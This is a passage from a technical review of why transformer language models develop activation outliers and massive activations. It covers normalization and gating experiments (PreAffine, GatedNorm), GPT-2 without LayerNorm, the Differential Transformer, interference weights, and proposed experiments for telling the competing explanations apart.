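If models use outliers to rescale the other coordinates, removing the outliers without a substitute should hurt performance, and giving a model another way to rescale its vectors should stop it from developing outliers. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested both predictions by training a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each.

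| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | +0.259 |
| Sigmoid instead of swish in the MLP layers | 1,300 | +0.011 |
| PreAffine | 2,800 → 640 | −0.003 |
| GatedNorm | 2,800 → 430 | −0.006 |

PreAffine and GatedNorm give the model a substitute for outliers. The baseline model for their rows already had gated attention and a largest activation of 2,800, and the changes in loss are relative to that baseline.

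### Taking outliers away

With DynamicTanh, a large coordinate cannot shrink the others, so growing one would not help the model rescale them. The rescaling account therefore fits the finding that large activations nearly disappear. So does the gradient account of Chen and colleagues, in which a long vector weakens gradients only because RMSNorm divides by its length.

The 0.259 rise in loss makes perplexity about 30 percent higher, but it probably overstates the harm from removing the outliers, because the DynamicTanh model was hard to train. With gated attention, it trained stably at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043, though it did best at 0.002. Adding another gate after each DynamicTanh layer narrowed the gap to the baseline from 0.084 to 0.018. DynamicTanh did no harm in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

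Qiu and colleagues also kept RMSNorm and clipped activations at 10, 100 or 1,000 during training, in models with and without gated attention. A head with a gate does not need a massive activation to do nothing, so if clipping still hurts a gated model, the damage is more likely to involve outlier dimensions. They conclude that constraining outliers without compensation makes a model worse.

Clipping also has side effects. Once a coordinate reaches the limit, small changes in the weights that write to it no longer affect the output, so those weights normally receive no gradient through it. A limit of 10 may also cut off ordinary coordinates in the deeper layers, where vectors are longer. These effects, rather than a lack of rescaling, could cause some of the damage. Models that avoid outliers through the choice of optimizer and a shared gain lose little or no performance.

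A gentler experiment replaces Swish with sigmoid in the SwiGLU layers. Each layer multiplies two linear projections of its input, one of which first passes through Swish. Swish grows without limit for large positive inputs, so the product can grow quadratically. Sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the product grows at most linearly. This change reduced the largest activation at the end of training from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. Qiu and colleagues attribute the higher loss to weaker rescaling, but sigmoid could just be a worse function for an MLP.

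They tested this by adding GatedNorm to both versions. The sigmoid model then did slightly better than the swish model, by 0.002 or 0.003 depending on the setup. If sigmoid were worse for an unrelated reason, it should have stayed worse. The reversal is better evidence for the rescaling account than the first comparison alone, although the differences are very small.

### PreAffine and GatedNorm

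PreAffine adds a learned multiplier $\lambda_1$ for each dimension before normalization:

$$\text{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x).$$

Unlike RMSNorm's usual gain, which acts after the division, the new multiplier can change the number that RMSNorm divides by. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions with ordinary coordinates of about 1, a coordinate has to reach about 45 to make up half of the squared length. The learned multiplier reached 7.19 in one dimension, where a coordinate of 6.3 would be enough. The gain in that dimension was only 0.06, so the model enlarges the coordinate for the division and discards most of it afterwards, as the baseline does with its outlier dimension.

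PreAffine thus moves much of the outlier out of the residual stream and into a parameter. In a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters, it reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, and no single dimension still stood out on nearly every token. Large activations still surged during the first 10 percent of training and then declined. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the multipliers are too small at first, so the model depends on real outliers until the multipliers grow.

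The growth of $\lambda_1$ in a few dimensions does not prove that the model benefits from it. PreAffine adds another parameter with one value per dimension, trained with Adam, and individual coordinates tend to grow large under those conditions anyway.

Outliers can also form without a tiny gain. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by He and colleagues, the pre-norm model with the highest kurtosis had no learned gains. If outliers rescale the other coordinates in that model, the weight matrices that multiply the normalized vector have to suppress the outlier instead of a gain doing so.

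GatedNorm adds a gate after the normalization:

$$y = \text{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big), \qquad y' = g \odot y.$$

In the 2-billion-parameter model, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the 2,048 normalized coordinates into 16 numbers, and $W_{\text{up}}$ turns these into 2,048 gates between 0 and 1. The gates add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2 percent of the total, and the team made the MLP layers slightly smaller to compensate. Each coordinate is now multiplied by its own gate, which depends on the token, so the model can shrink a layer's input without an outlier.

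The tiny gains disappeared along with the outliers. With GatedNorm, every gain was within 0.73 of 1. The rescaling account predicts this, because a model without a large coordinate has nothing to suppress after normalization.

### A single gate for the whole vector

Qiu and colleagues also tried one gate per vector instead of one per coordinate. The single gate reduced the outlier dimensions about as much, but the loss stayed close to the baseline's.

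Through RMSNorm, an outlier can only multiply all the other coordinates by the same factor, and a single gate does this directly. Outliers shrink when such a gate is available, which supports the claim that models use them for rescaling. But if the loss hardly changes with a single gate, replacing the outlier with a gate has little advantage in itself. The lower loss with separate gates must then come mostly from shrinking some coordinates more than others, which an outlier cannot do.

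This limits what we can learn about noise suppression from GatedNorm. Shrinking everything by the same factor leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, whereas separate gates can improve it. GatedNorm could therefore lower the loss by reducing noise, but it would then be doing something the outliers did not do. The gates also let each layer multiply two functions of its input, which has many uses besides filtering. Qiu and colleagues did not measure interference in any of these models.

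They also say they did not investigate why training needs rescaling. The abstract of Qiu's talk describes rescaling as crucial for "stabilizing high-dimensional optimization", which is a claim about training, not about how a trained model uses its features.

A gate's success as a substitute for outliers depends on more than its ability to rescale. With separate gates, replacing sigmoid with tanh, swish or no function at all made the outliers unstable during training. With a single gate, all three changes made training diverge. Qiu and colleagues argue that a gate needs a bounded range and fine control near zero. Tanh is also bounded, so a bounded range is not enough. Unlike sigmoid, tanh can be negative and reverse the sign of the whole vector.

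### Small differences and larger models

The improvements in loss are tiny. A drop of 0.003 lowers perplexity by 0.3 percent, and a drop of 0.006 by 0.6 percent. Qiu and colleagues report one value for each setting, with no range over repeated runs, and changing only the random seed could plausibly shift the loss by 0.003. The PreAffine result is therefore best read as showing that the method does not hurt performance. The evidence that GatedNorm improves performance is somewhat stronger, because it lowered the loss in models with three kinds of attention (ordinary, linear and a mixture of both). The reductions in the largest activation are far too big to be caused by the choice of seed.

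The team then trained two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the MLP parameters. One has 7.4 billion parameters, 1.7 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The other has 24.6 billion, 2.7 billion of them active, and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Model | Gated attention only | With PreAffine | With GatedNorm |
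|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 billion parameters | 41.7 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| 24.6 billion parameters | 52.7 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| 24.6 billion, weights and activations in 4 bits | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |

GatedNorm improved the average benchmark score by 1.4 points in the smaller model and 2.1 points in the larger one. Much of the larger model's gain comes from a single mathematics benchmark, which rose by 8.8 points, and without it the average gain is 1.4 points. That benchmark rose by only 1.3 points in the smaller model, so the larger model's jump may be partly luck.

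PreAffine lost 2.8 points from 4-bit compression, compared with 1.5 for the baseline and 1.2 for GatedNorm, even though its residual stream had smaller extreme values than the baseline's. Qiu and colleagues explain that PreAffine only relocates the outliers, which still appear inside the normalization step. A smaller maximum in the residual stream therefore doesn't reliably show that a model has stopped using outliers.

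### Suppressing outlier dimensions in a vision model

*DINOv3* (2025), a report on a family of vision transformers, describes outlier dimensions that mattered more during training than afterwards. In early versions of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, some background patches had unusually long vectors. Adding four register tokens removed these long vectors, but a few dimensions still reached very large values in every patch of every image. These values grew with depth and during training.

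DINOv3 reports that trying to suppress these dimensions with an L2 penalty, which adds their squared values to the training loss, reduced performance. Removing the dimensions from the trained model made no significant difference. The final LayerNorm had also learned to scale them down strongly. DINOv3 concludes that the dimensions play a significant role in training but carry mostly trivial information.

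This pattern differs from that of BERT and large language models, where zeroing outlier dimensions in a finished model severely damages it. We would expect this difference if the dimensions here help optimization but are unnecessary once training ends. The pattern is harder to explain if the finished model relies on them to suppress noise, because removing them should then make its features less accurate.

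This evidence is limited because the report gives no numbers for either test and does not specify at which layers the team removed the dimensions. If they removed them only from the output, the result would be unsurprising, since a classifier trained on the output can ignore a nearly constant coordinate. The penalty may have hurt training for other reasons, since it adds a second objective, and a strong one can interfere with learning even if the model has no use for the large values.

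### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Researchers can also wait until after training to remove the normalization that outliers act through, which avoids the instability of training without it from the start. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first did this with GPT-2 small. Removing LayerNorm from every layer at once broke the model irreparably, so he replaced it gradually, as described earlier, while fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens.

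The first token and the end-of-text token needed a separate constant because their vectors have a much larger standard deviation. Heimersheim removed this exception toward the end. In the attention layers, the values were more sensitive to the change than the queries and keys.

His best model reached a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a control with the same fine-tuning. On a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. He estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. This increase in loss is small for an interpretability study, but about eight times the improvement GatedNorm brought in the Qwen team's 2-billion-parameter model.

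Baroni and colleagues, who extended the method to GPT-2 XL, also measured its effect on the first token. In the original GPT-2 medium, the length of that token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. With LayerNorm removed, the length stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, similar to that of other tokens.

The massive activation probably had to shrink for the model to keep working. LayerNorm scales a vector of length 3,600 down to the same size as any other, but dividing by a constant carries its extra length into the keys, values and MLP inputs. The fine-tuning also penalized differences in vector size between tokens, although the team saw the first token's vector shrink even without this penalty. The shrinkage therefore doesn't establish that the massive activation's purpose was to rescale anything.

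The attention sinks mostly survived. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that in ordinary GPT-2, massive activations appear two layers before the sinks, which suggests that the activations help create the sinks. But after fine-tuning, the model can keep most of its sinks without an unusually long first vector. Baroni and colleagues did not examine individual coordinates on ordinary tokens, so we don't know what happened to the outlier dimensions.

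As described earlier, the neurons that regulate confidence stopped working in these models, and the models became overconfident. This could explain the remaining gap in loss. Those neurons act through the final LayerNorm, so if their failure accounted for most of the gap, keeping that LayerNorm should give a clear advantage. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) provides a rough test. It fades out all the internal LayerNorms of GPT-2 together, using a gate that falls from 1 to 0, and keeps only the final one. The resulting losses were in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models, which suggests that the disabled neurons don't account for most of the gap. However, the training procedures differ, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that overconfidence has additional causes.

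### Cancelling noise in attention

One architecture explicitly aims to suppress noise, and it also has smaller outliers. *Differential Transformer* (2024) gives each attention head two sets of queries and keys and subtracts one attention pattern from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right)V,$$

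where $\lambda$ is learned. Suppose a text contains one relevant token and nine irrelevant ones. The first pattern gives the relevant token a weight of 0.28 and each of the others 0.08. The second gives all ten tokens 0.10. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the difference is 0.20 for the relevant token and exactly zero for the rest.

In the paper, "attention noise" means attention to irrelevant context. In a test that hides facts in a long text, with the answer placed at the end of the text, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer gave 9 percent of its attention to the answer and 49 percent to irrelevant text. The differential version gave 40 percent to the answer and 1 percent to irrelevant text. At 1.4 billion parameters, the differential version had a language-modeling loss of 3.062, compared with 3.087 for the ordinary transformer.

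The largest attention score before the softmax fell from 318 to 39. The next table gives the largest values in the layers' outputs, measured on 400,000 tokens.

| Model | Largest | 10th largest | 100th largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3,609 | 3,552 | 2,448 | 0.6 |
| Differential Transformer | 1,688 | 1,624 | 741 | 1.2 |

These extreme values are probably massive activations. A dimension that was about equally large on most tokens would produce hundreds of thousands of similar values, but here the 100th largest value is 31 percent smaller than the 10th largest in the ordinary transformer and 54 percent smaller in the differential transformer. The measurements therefore provide little information about outlier dimensions. The differential transformer still has values more than 1,000 times its median.

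The need for heads to do nothing could explain the smaller outliers. An ordinary softmax brings a weight close to zero only if the scores differ greatly, while subtraction can do it with moderate scores. In the original design, though, subtraction cannot switch a head off, because each head normalizes its own output, which scales a small remainder back up to full length. A sink would still be useful because its value vector is nearly constant, so the normalized output would be too, and later layers could compensate for it. This may be why massive activations persist.

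*Differential Transformer V2* describes a later design that drops this normalization and computes $\lambda$ separately for each token and head, using a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. Each head's attention weights then sum to $1-\lambda$, so a head can nearly switch off when $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the two patterns agree. The V2 post reports lower loss, fewer gradient spikes and smaller outliers in production-scale models. Because the new design partly gates attention, the smaller outliers could come from the gating as much as from the noise cancellation.

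Attention noise, like over-mixing, consists of accurate information from the wrong tokens, so it differs from interference. Interference can still contribute to attention noise, because queries and keys read overlapping features and the resulting errors affect the attention scores. But subtracting one attention pattern from another is poorly suited to removing these errors. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) describes the method as cancelling common-mode noise, noise that both patterns share. The two patterns use different queries and keys, so they read different directions and their interference errors should be largely unrelated. As a rough guide, subtracting 0.8 times one error from an unrelated error of the same size leaves an error about 28 percent larger than the original.

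Averaging would work better against errors of this kind. *Integral Transformer* (2025) treats attention noise as random fluctuations around zero in the scores and averages several sets of scores before the softmax. Averaging two sets with unrelated errors would reduce the error by about 29 percent. But this would correct only the attention scores, leaving the interference in the residual stream and the MLP layers' readings unchanged.

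## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Removing a model's outliers makes the model worse. Most of the explanations are consistent with this finding, because a model can come to depend on a large coordinate whatever caused it. The explanations differ more clearly in the predictions below, where "average" means the outlier's mean value over many tokens or, for a massive activation, its mean value at the same token over many texts.

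| Explanation | When interference rises | Outlier set to its average | Outlier zeroed, old divisor kept | What should replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Larger outliers in models with more interference | Little damage | More false readings | Learned biases |
| Rescaling against interference | Outlier grows faster than the rest of the vector | Damage on tokens with unusual amounts of interference | Little damage | A gate that responds to interference |
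| Rescaling for stable training | No relationship | Little damage | Little damage | Another way to control scale or gradients during training |
| Attention no-op | No relationship | Little damage | Weaker sinks | Gated attention |
| Frequent-word default | No relationship | Little damage | Fewer frequent words predicted | A learned bias for each vocabulary token |
| Optimizer | No relationship | No prediction | No prediction | An optimizer that favors no coordinate |

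The optimizer explanation concerns only why outliers lie along single coordinates, so it can be true together with any of the others.

### Separating an outlier's content from its effect on scale

Setting an outlier to zero removes its constant contribution and any information in its variation between tokens. It also enlarges all the other coordinates after normalization, by a factor of ten in the earlier example of an outlier of 640. A rise in loss could come from any of these changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value that can push a model far from its usual activations, whereas replacing an activation with its average removes only the information that varies.

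Researchers can separate these effects by controlling the outlier's normalized value and the divisor for the other coordinates at each normalization step.

| Variant | Outlier's normalized value | Divisor for the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zeroing | Zero | Recomputed without the outlier |
| Remove only the content | Zero | Original |
| Change only the scale | Original | Recomputed without the outlier |
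| Average the content | Average | Original |
| Average the scale | Original | Recomputed with the outlier at its average |

If the outlier supplies thresholds, removing only its content should let through more false readings, while replacing that content with its average should do little harm. If it rescales against interference, replacing the scale with its average should do harm, mostly on tokens with unusually high or low interference.

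Changing only the scale gives a result that is hard to interpret, because the later weights were trained on inputs of a certain size. Making those inputs ten times larger would damage the model even if the outlier had no useful function. Averaging the scale across tokens avoids this problem because it keeps the usual amount of shrinking and removes only its variation.

These tests should record the model's confidence as well as its loss. When Baroni and colleagues disabled three confidence-regulating neurons in GPT-2 medium together, the entropy of the predictions fell by more than 3 percent, but the loss changed by only about 0.1 percent.

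Stolfo and colleagues kept the divisor fixed at the final LayerNorm. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) fixes it at every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, in a study of attention heads that take over a task when the main heads are removed. With the divisor fixed, these backup heads kept 81 percent of the increase in their effect, so rescaling accounted for only a small part of the increase. The same procedure would work for outlier dimensions.

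Gradients also mix content with scale. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that gradient methods underestimate a component's importance because they include the divisor's response. For an outlier $h_k$ that makes up a share $r^2$ of the squared length,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{h_k}{\text{RMS}(h)} = \frac{1-r^2}{\text{RMS}(h)}.$$

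If an outlier dimension contributes 99 percent of the sum of squares in the normalization divisor, the derivative of its normalized value with respect to its input is only a hundredth of what it would be with a fixed divisor. A gradient-based search for important dimensions could therefore miss an outlier on which the model depends heavily. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing gradients avoids this problem.

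Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, ran several of these variants on massive activations. Their models use ordinary attention in every third layer and linear attention in the others. They changed the first token's four largest coordinates at the input of each ordinary attention layer. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of information extraction and question answering.

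| Change | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest coordinates zeroed | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Same, with the old divisor | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Four largest set to their average over the prompt's tokens | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four random coordinates zeroed | 29.3% | 47.1% |

Keeping the old divisor undid less than half of the damage in the smaller model and increased the damage in the larger one, so the enlargement of the other coordinates cannot be the main cause. This fits the attention account, because a sink token needs its massive activations to produce a distinctive key.

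Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B works normally with its massive activations set to their averages over texts, which are still extreme values. Su and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a prompt instead, which would explain why their result seems to differ. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,600 and the others are near zero, the average over tokens is about 2.6, so the replacement removes nearly all of the massive activation. An average over tokens would suit an outlier dimension, which is large on most tokens. The proposed experiment is to run the full set of variants on outlier dimensions.

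Video generators also provide direct evidence of rescaling. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026), erasing massive activations strengthened the layers' updates to the residual stream at the affected tokens, and amplifying the activations weakened those updates. The size of a massive activation can therefore control the size of a layer's update, although changing it also changes the update's content.

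Random coordinates are a weak control because they are small. Su and colleagues looked for four other coordinates whose removal would change the vector by a similar amount and found none in 4,096 cases per model. The largest alternatives typically had 7 percent of the target's length in the smaller model and 17 percent in the larger one.

Removing one dimension at a time can also hide an effect. In a partly trained Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the sink's three main coordinates lowered the attention weight on the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

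### Toy models with adjustable interference

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the simplest place to vary interference is a toy model. If $x$ lists the strengths of the features, the model of Elhage and colleagues computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) controls sparsity by setting each feature to zero unless its random strength exceeds a threshold $S$, so a feature is active with probability $1-S$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how the matrix $W^\top W$ shows the interference directly. Its diagonal entries carry each feature to its own output, and its off-diagonal entries carry false signals.

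The proposed test adds normalization:

$$h = Wx + c, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(V\,\text{RMSNorm}(h) + b),$$

where $V$ is a separate readout matrix and $c$ is a learned vector that lets the model write a constant. No published version that looks for outliers seems to exist.

The model should report which features are present, not how strong they are. Otherwise it could develop a constant coordinate just to preserve the scale that RMSNorm removes. For the same reason, every input in the first set of runs should have the same number of active features. The threshold explanation then predicts a large constant component only if features outnumber dimensions and the readout has no bias.

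An experiment that tests rescaling against interference needs inputs with different numbers of active features. Even this simple model could produce a suitable outlier if every feature added the same amount to one coordinate, because that coordinate would then be proportional to the number of active features. Doubling that number would double the coordinate but raise the typical interference by only 41 percent.

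Each setting needs one run with Adam and one with an optimizer that favors no coordinate, such as SGD. RMSNorm should use a single shared gain. If Adam alone causes outliers, they should appear under Adam even when the model has enough dimensions to avoid interference. If interference creates a large component and Adam only aligns it with a coordinate, the component should grow with interference under both optimizers but line up with a coordinate only under Adam.

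Kurtosis would miss the component under SGD. A second measure, which rotation doesn't change, is $\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses this ratio to measure the severity of outliers. If a stream has 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, a constant component of length 640 gives a ratio of 10 in any direction.

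Sparsity is an imperfect measure of interference, because when most features are active at once, the model may drop many of them and have little interference left. Researchers should therefore compare outliers with the measured overlaps rather than with sparsity. The stream should also have at least a few hundred dimensions, since kurtosis cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A negative result would not rule out noise suppression in language models, because this toy model has no attention and only one layer that could use an outlier.

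### Measuring interference in a trained model

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats $W^\top W$ as a set of connections between features. In its first example, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions, and each should affect only its own output. The paper considers two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a connection's weight and the ideal weight it would have without compression. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

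Olah and colleagues trained two copies of the toy model with different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not distinguish them. They describe these results as preliminary.

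Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the loss-based definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a learned approximation built from 4,096 sparse features, then multiplied the matrices along every path to get 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight describes a direct effect, such as the effect of one input token on the score of one output token.

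The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favors "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse.

They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities change without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads to the score of output token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

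where $s$ is the activation at the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight therefore has little effect if its output token is never plausible when the source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\big],$$

where $t$ is the correct next token and $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always zero. The first is negative whenever the weight has any effect, so removing the weight lowers the loss.

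Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent were helpful on average. The total harm from the harmful weights was about 8 percent of the total benefit from the helpful ones, although the effects of single weights do not add up exactly. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

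This transformer has neither normalization nor biases, so a small model can apparently limit the harm from interference without rescaling. Its layers can also get something like a bias from ordinary inputs. For one feature that responds to line breaks, two position-dependent inputs nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant input of at most about 30 percent of the feature's threshold.

Retraining this model with RMSNorm is a natural next test. Turner and colleagues relied on the lack of normalization, because it makes each path a fixed product of matrices. RMSNorm multiplies each path by $1/\text{RMS}(x)$, which differs between tokens. The measurement still works if researchers record this factor, and the effectiveness of a path through a final RMSNorm becomes

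$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{s^2}{\text{RMS}(x)^2}\,p_j(1-p_j)\right].$$

If outliers appear, researchers could compute the weights' helpfulness twice, once with the real normalization divisor and once with the outlier's contribution to it fixed at its average. If outliers counter interference through rescaling, harmful weights should do more damage when the average is used. Researchers could also add biases to half of the runs to test the threshold explanation, and change the width of the residual stream to vary interference while keeping the text the same.

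The original model needed only about 98 million tokens, so many such runs are practical. The main weakness is that an outlier coordinate may be useful only when many layers share it, so a one-layer model might not develop one. If it doesn't, a four-layer version would be a better test, since BERT-small has four layers and does have outliers.

### How outliers distort feature dictionaries

In larger models, these measurements depend on a dictionary of learned feature directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Outliers can distort this dictionary, which can create a false relationship between outliers and interference or hide a real one.

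A dimension that is large on every token can keep learned features from ever activating. At the start of training, a feature with weights $w$ receives the input

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

If the constant part $w\cdot\mu$ is negative enough, ReLU turns the feature off on every token, and it gets no gradient with which to improve. Simon and colleagues derive the share of features that start out dead in this way:

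$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26\,\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 4.26 applies to a sample of 100,000 tokens. The share is about 1 in 100,000 when $\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is 1, but 34 percent when it is 10.

Subtracting the average vector before training solves most of the problem. In the protein model ESM3, it reduced the share of features that were dead at the start, counting all causes, from 83 percent to almost none. The researchers could train dictionaries without dead features for every language model in their study, so this distortion matters more for vision and protein models.

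Subtracting the average does not remove massive activations, which can account for most of the variance. A value of 2,600 on one token in 128 contributes a variance of about 52,000, or 93 percent of the total if 4,096 ordinary coordinates each contribute a variance of 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The paper's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

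The dictionaries often rebuilt the dominant direction from dozens of features that each pointed partly along it and whose other components cancelled out. The set of features differed between training runs. In GPT-2, of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, an average of 47 had no close match in another run.

Such features would make interference look much larger than it is. If two of them each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the dominant direction, that alone adds 0.09 to their cosine similarity with each other, compared with a typical 0.016 between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The false interference would also be greatest on tokens with massive activations, so it would correlate with those activations even if there were no real interference.

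Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For some models, leaving out the first token is enough. This lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries, left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text and normalized the inputs, and Delisle and Tan found little distortion in its dictionaries.

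Removing the dominant direction also keeps a massive activation from contributing to the interference estimate it will be compared with. If a model has several independent outlier dimensions, researchers would need to remove more than one direction. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44 to 68 percent of all features match between runs, so researchers should repeat any interference estimate with several dictionaries.

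### Adding interference before an outlier forms

A more direct proposal is to add interference at an early layer and check whether later layers write larger outliers. The control is random noise of the same length, which lengthens the vector equally.

In the earlier example, 100 features of strength 1 are active in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the target is an absent feature, and 100 other absent features are added at a strength of 0.2. This is too weak for any of them to look present if the threshold is 0.5.

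| Added vector, length about 2 | False signal at the target |
|---|---|
| 100 features, all with an overlap of +1/64 | 0.31 |
| 100 features, half with +1/64 and half with −1/64 | 0 |
| Random noise | About 0.03 in size |

All three additions lengthen the original vector by about 2 percent, but they cause very different amounts of interference at the target.

A false signal in one feature is unlikely to make a model develop an outlier, so the test has to affect many features at once. If feature directions filled the space evenly, every added vector of the same length would cause the same total squared false signal. But features with related meanings tend to cluster, so researchers could compare the effects of adding features from crowded regions, features from emptier regions, and random noise.

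If outliers respond to interference, they should grow most after additions from crowded regions. If they respond only to the vector's length, all three additions should have the same effect. If they are constant, none of the additions should change them. The addition has to come before the layer that writes the outlier, because an outlier that already exists may persist whatever is added.

The main confound is that a crowded region may contain common topics, and the outlier could respond to the topic instead of the interference. The test should therefore use many unrelated clusters. Toy models with known feature directions would be a good place to try the method first.

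### Comparing outliers with interference token by token

Researchers could also look for the relationship in ordinary text without changing the model. With $n$ features, the typical false reading on token $t$ is

$$N_t = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}a_{tj}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)\Big)^2},$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on that token. The dictionary must exclude the outlier, or the outlier's own size would inflate $N_t$. The proposed analysis fits

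$$\log|c_t| = \alpha + \beta\log N_t + \text{controls},$$

where $c_t$ is the outlier's value.

A constant outlier gives $\beta = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the outlier's share of the vector stays about the same, since interference is roughly proportional to the length of the rest of the vector. If the outlier rescales the vector to counter interference, that share must rise as interference grows, so $\beta$ must be greater than 1.

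The experiments should control for the token's position and frequency. Puccetti and colleagues found that outlier values in BERT depend on frequency, and common words may also have unusual numbers of active features. The most convincing comparison would use the same word at similar positions in different texts, such as "bank" in articles about finance and about fishing. The first token and delimiters need a separate analysis because massive activations tend to occur there.

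Errors in the estimate of $N_t$ pull $\beta$ toward zero, so a low $\beta$ could result from a poor dictionary. Comparing the estimates from two separately trained dictionaries would show how large these errors are. Even a high $\beta$ would not prove that interference makes the outlier grow, since something else in the text could affect both.

### Comparing models with and without outliers

If outliers suppress noise, a model without them must tolerate more interference or handle it in another way. Models trained with OrthoAdam or Muon can be compared with models that have outliers at nearly equal loss. The proposed test is to train dictionaries of the same size on one model of each kind, with equal reconstruction error outside the dominant directions, and compare how often absent features exceed their thresholds.

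More false readings in the outlier-free model would support the hypothesis. Equal numbers in the two models would be ambiguous without also measuring $\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, because the outlier-free model may contain the same large component spread over many coordinates. The optimizer may also change which features the model learns, so OrthoAdam would be a better choice than Muon because it differs from Adam mainly in the coordinates it uses.

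The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are another useful comparison. Their divisor is constant, so the virtual weights between neighboring layers are fixed, as in Turner and colleagues' transformer. If rescaling suppresses interference in the original GPT-2, harmful weights should do more damage in the models without LayerNorm, unless further training has compensated for them.

Learned gates offer a more direct measurement. Qiu and colleagues found that the version of GatedNorm with one gate for the whole vector reduces outlier dimensions. That gate takes over the rescaling, and its value is easy to record. If it serves to suppress interference, it should close further on tokens with a higher $N_t$, even after accounting for position and frequency. Fixing the gate at its average for each layer should then increase false readings most on those tokens. The version with separate gates would be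 less informative about the original outliers because it does more than rescale.

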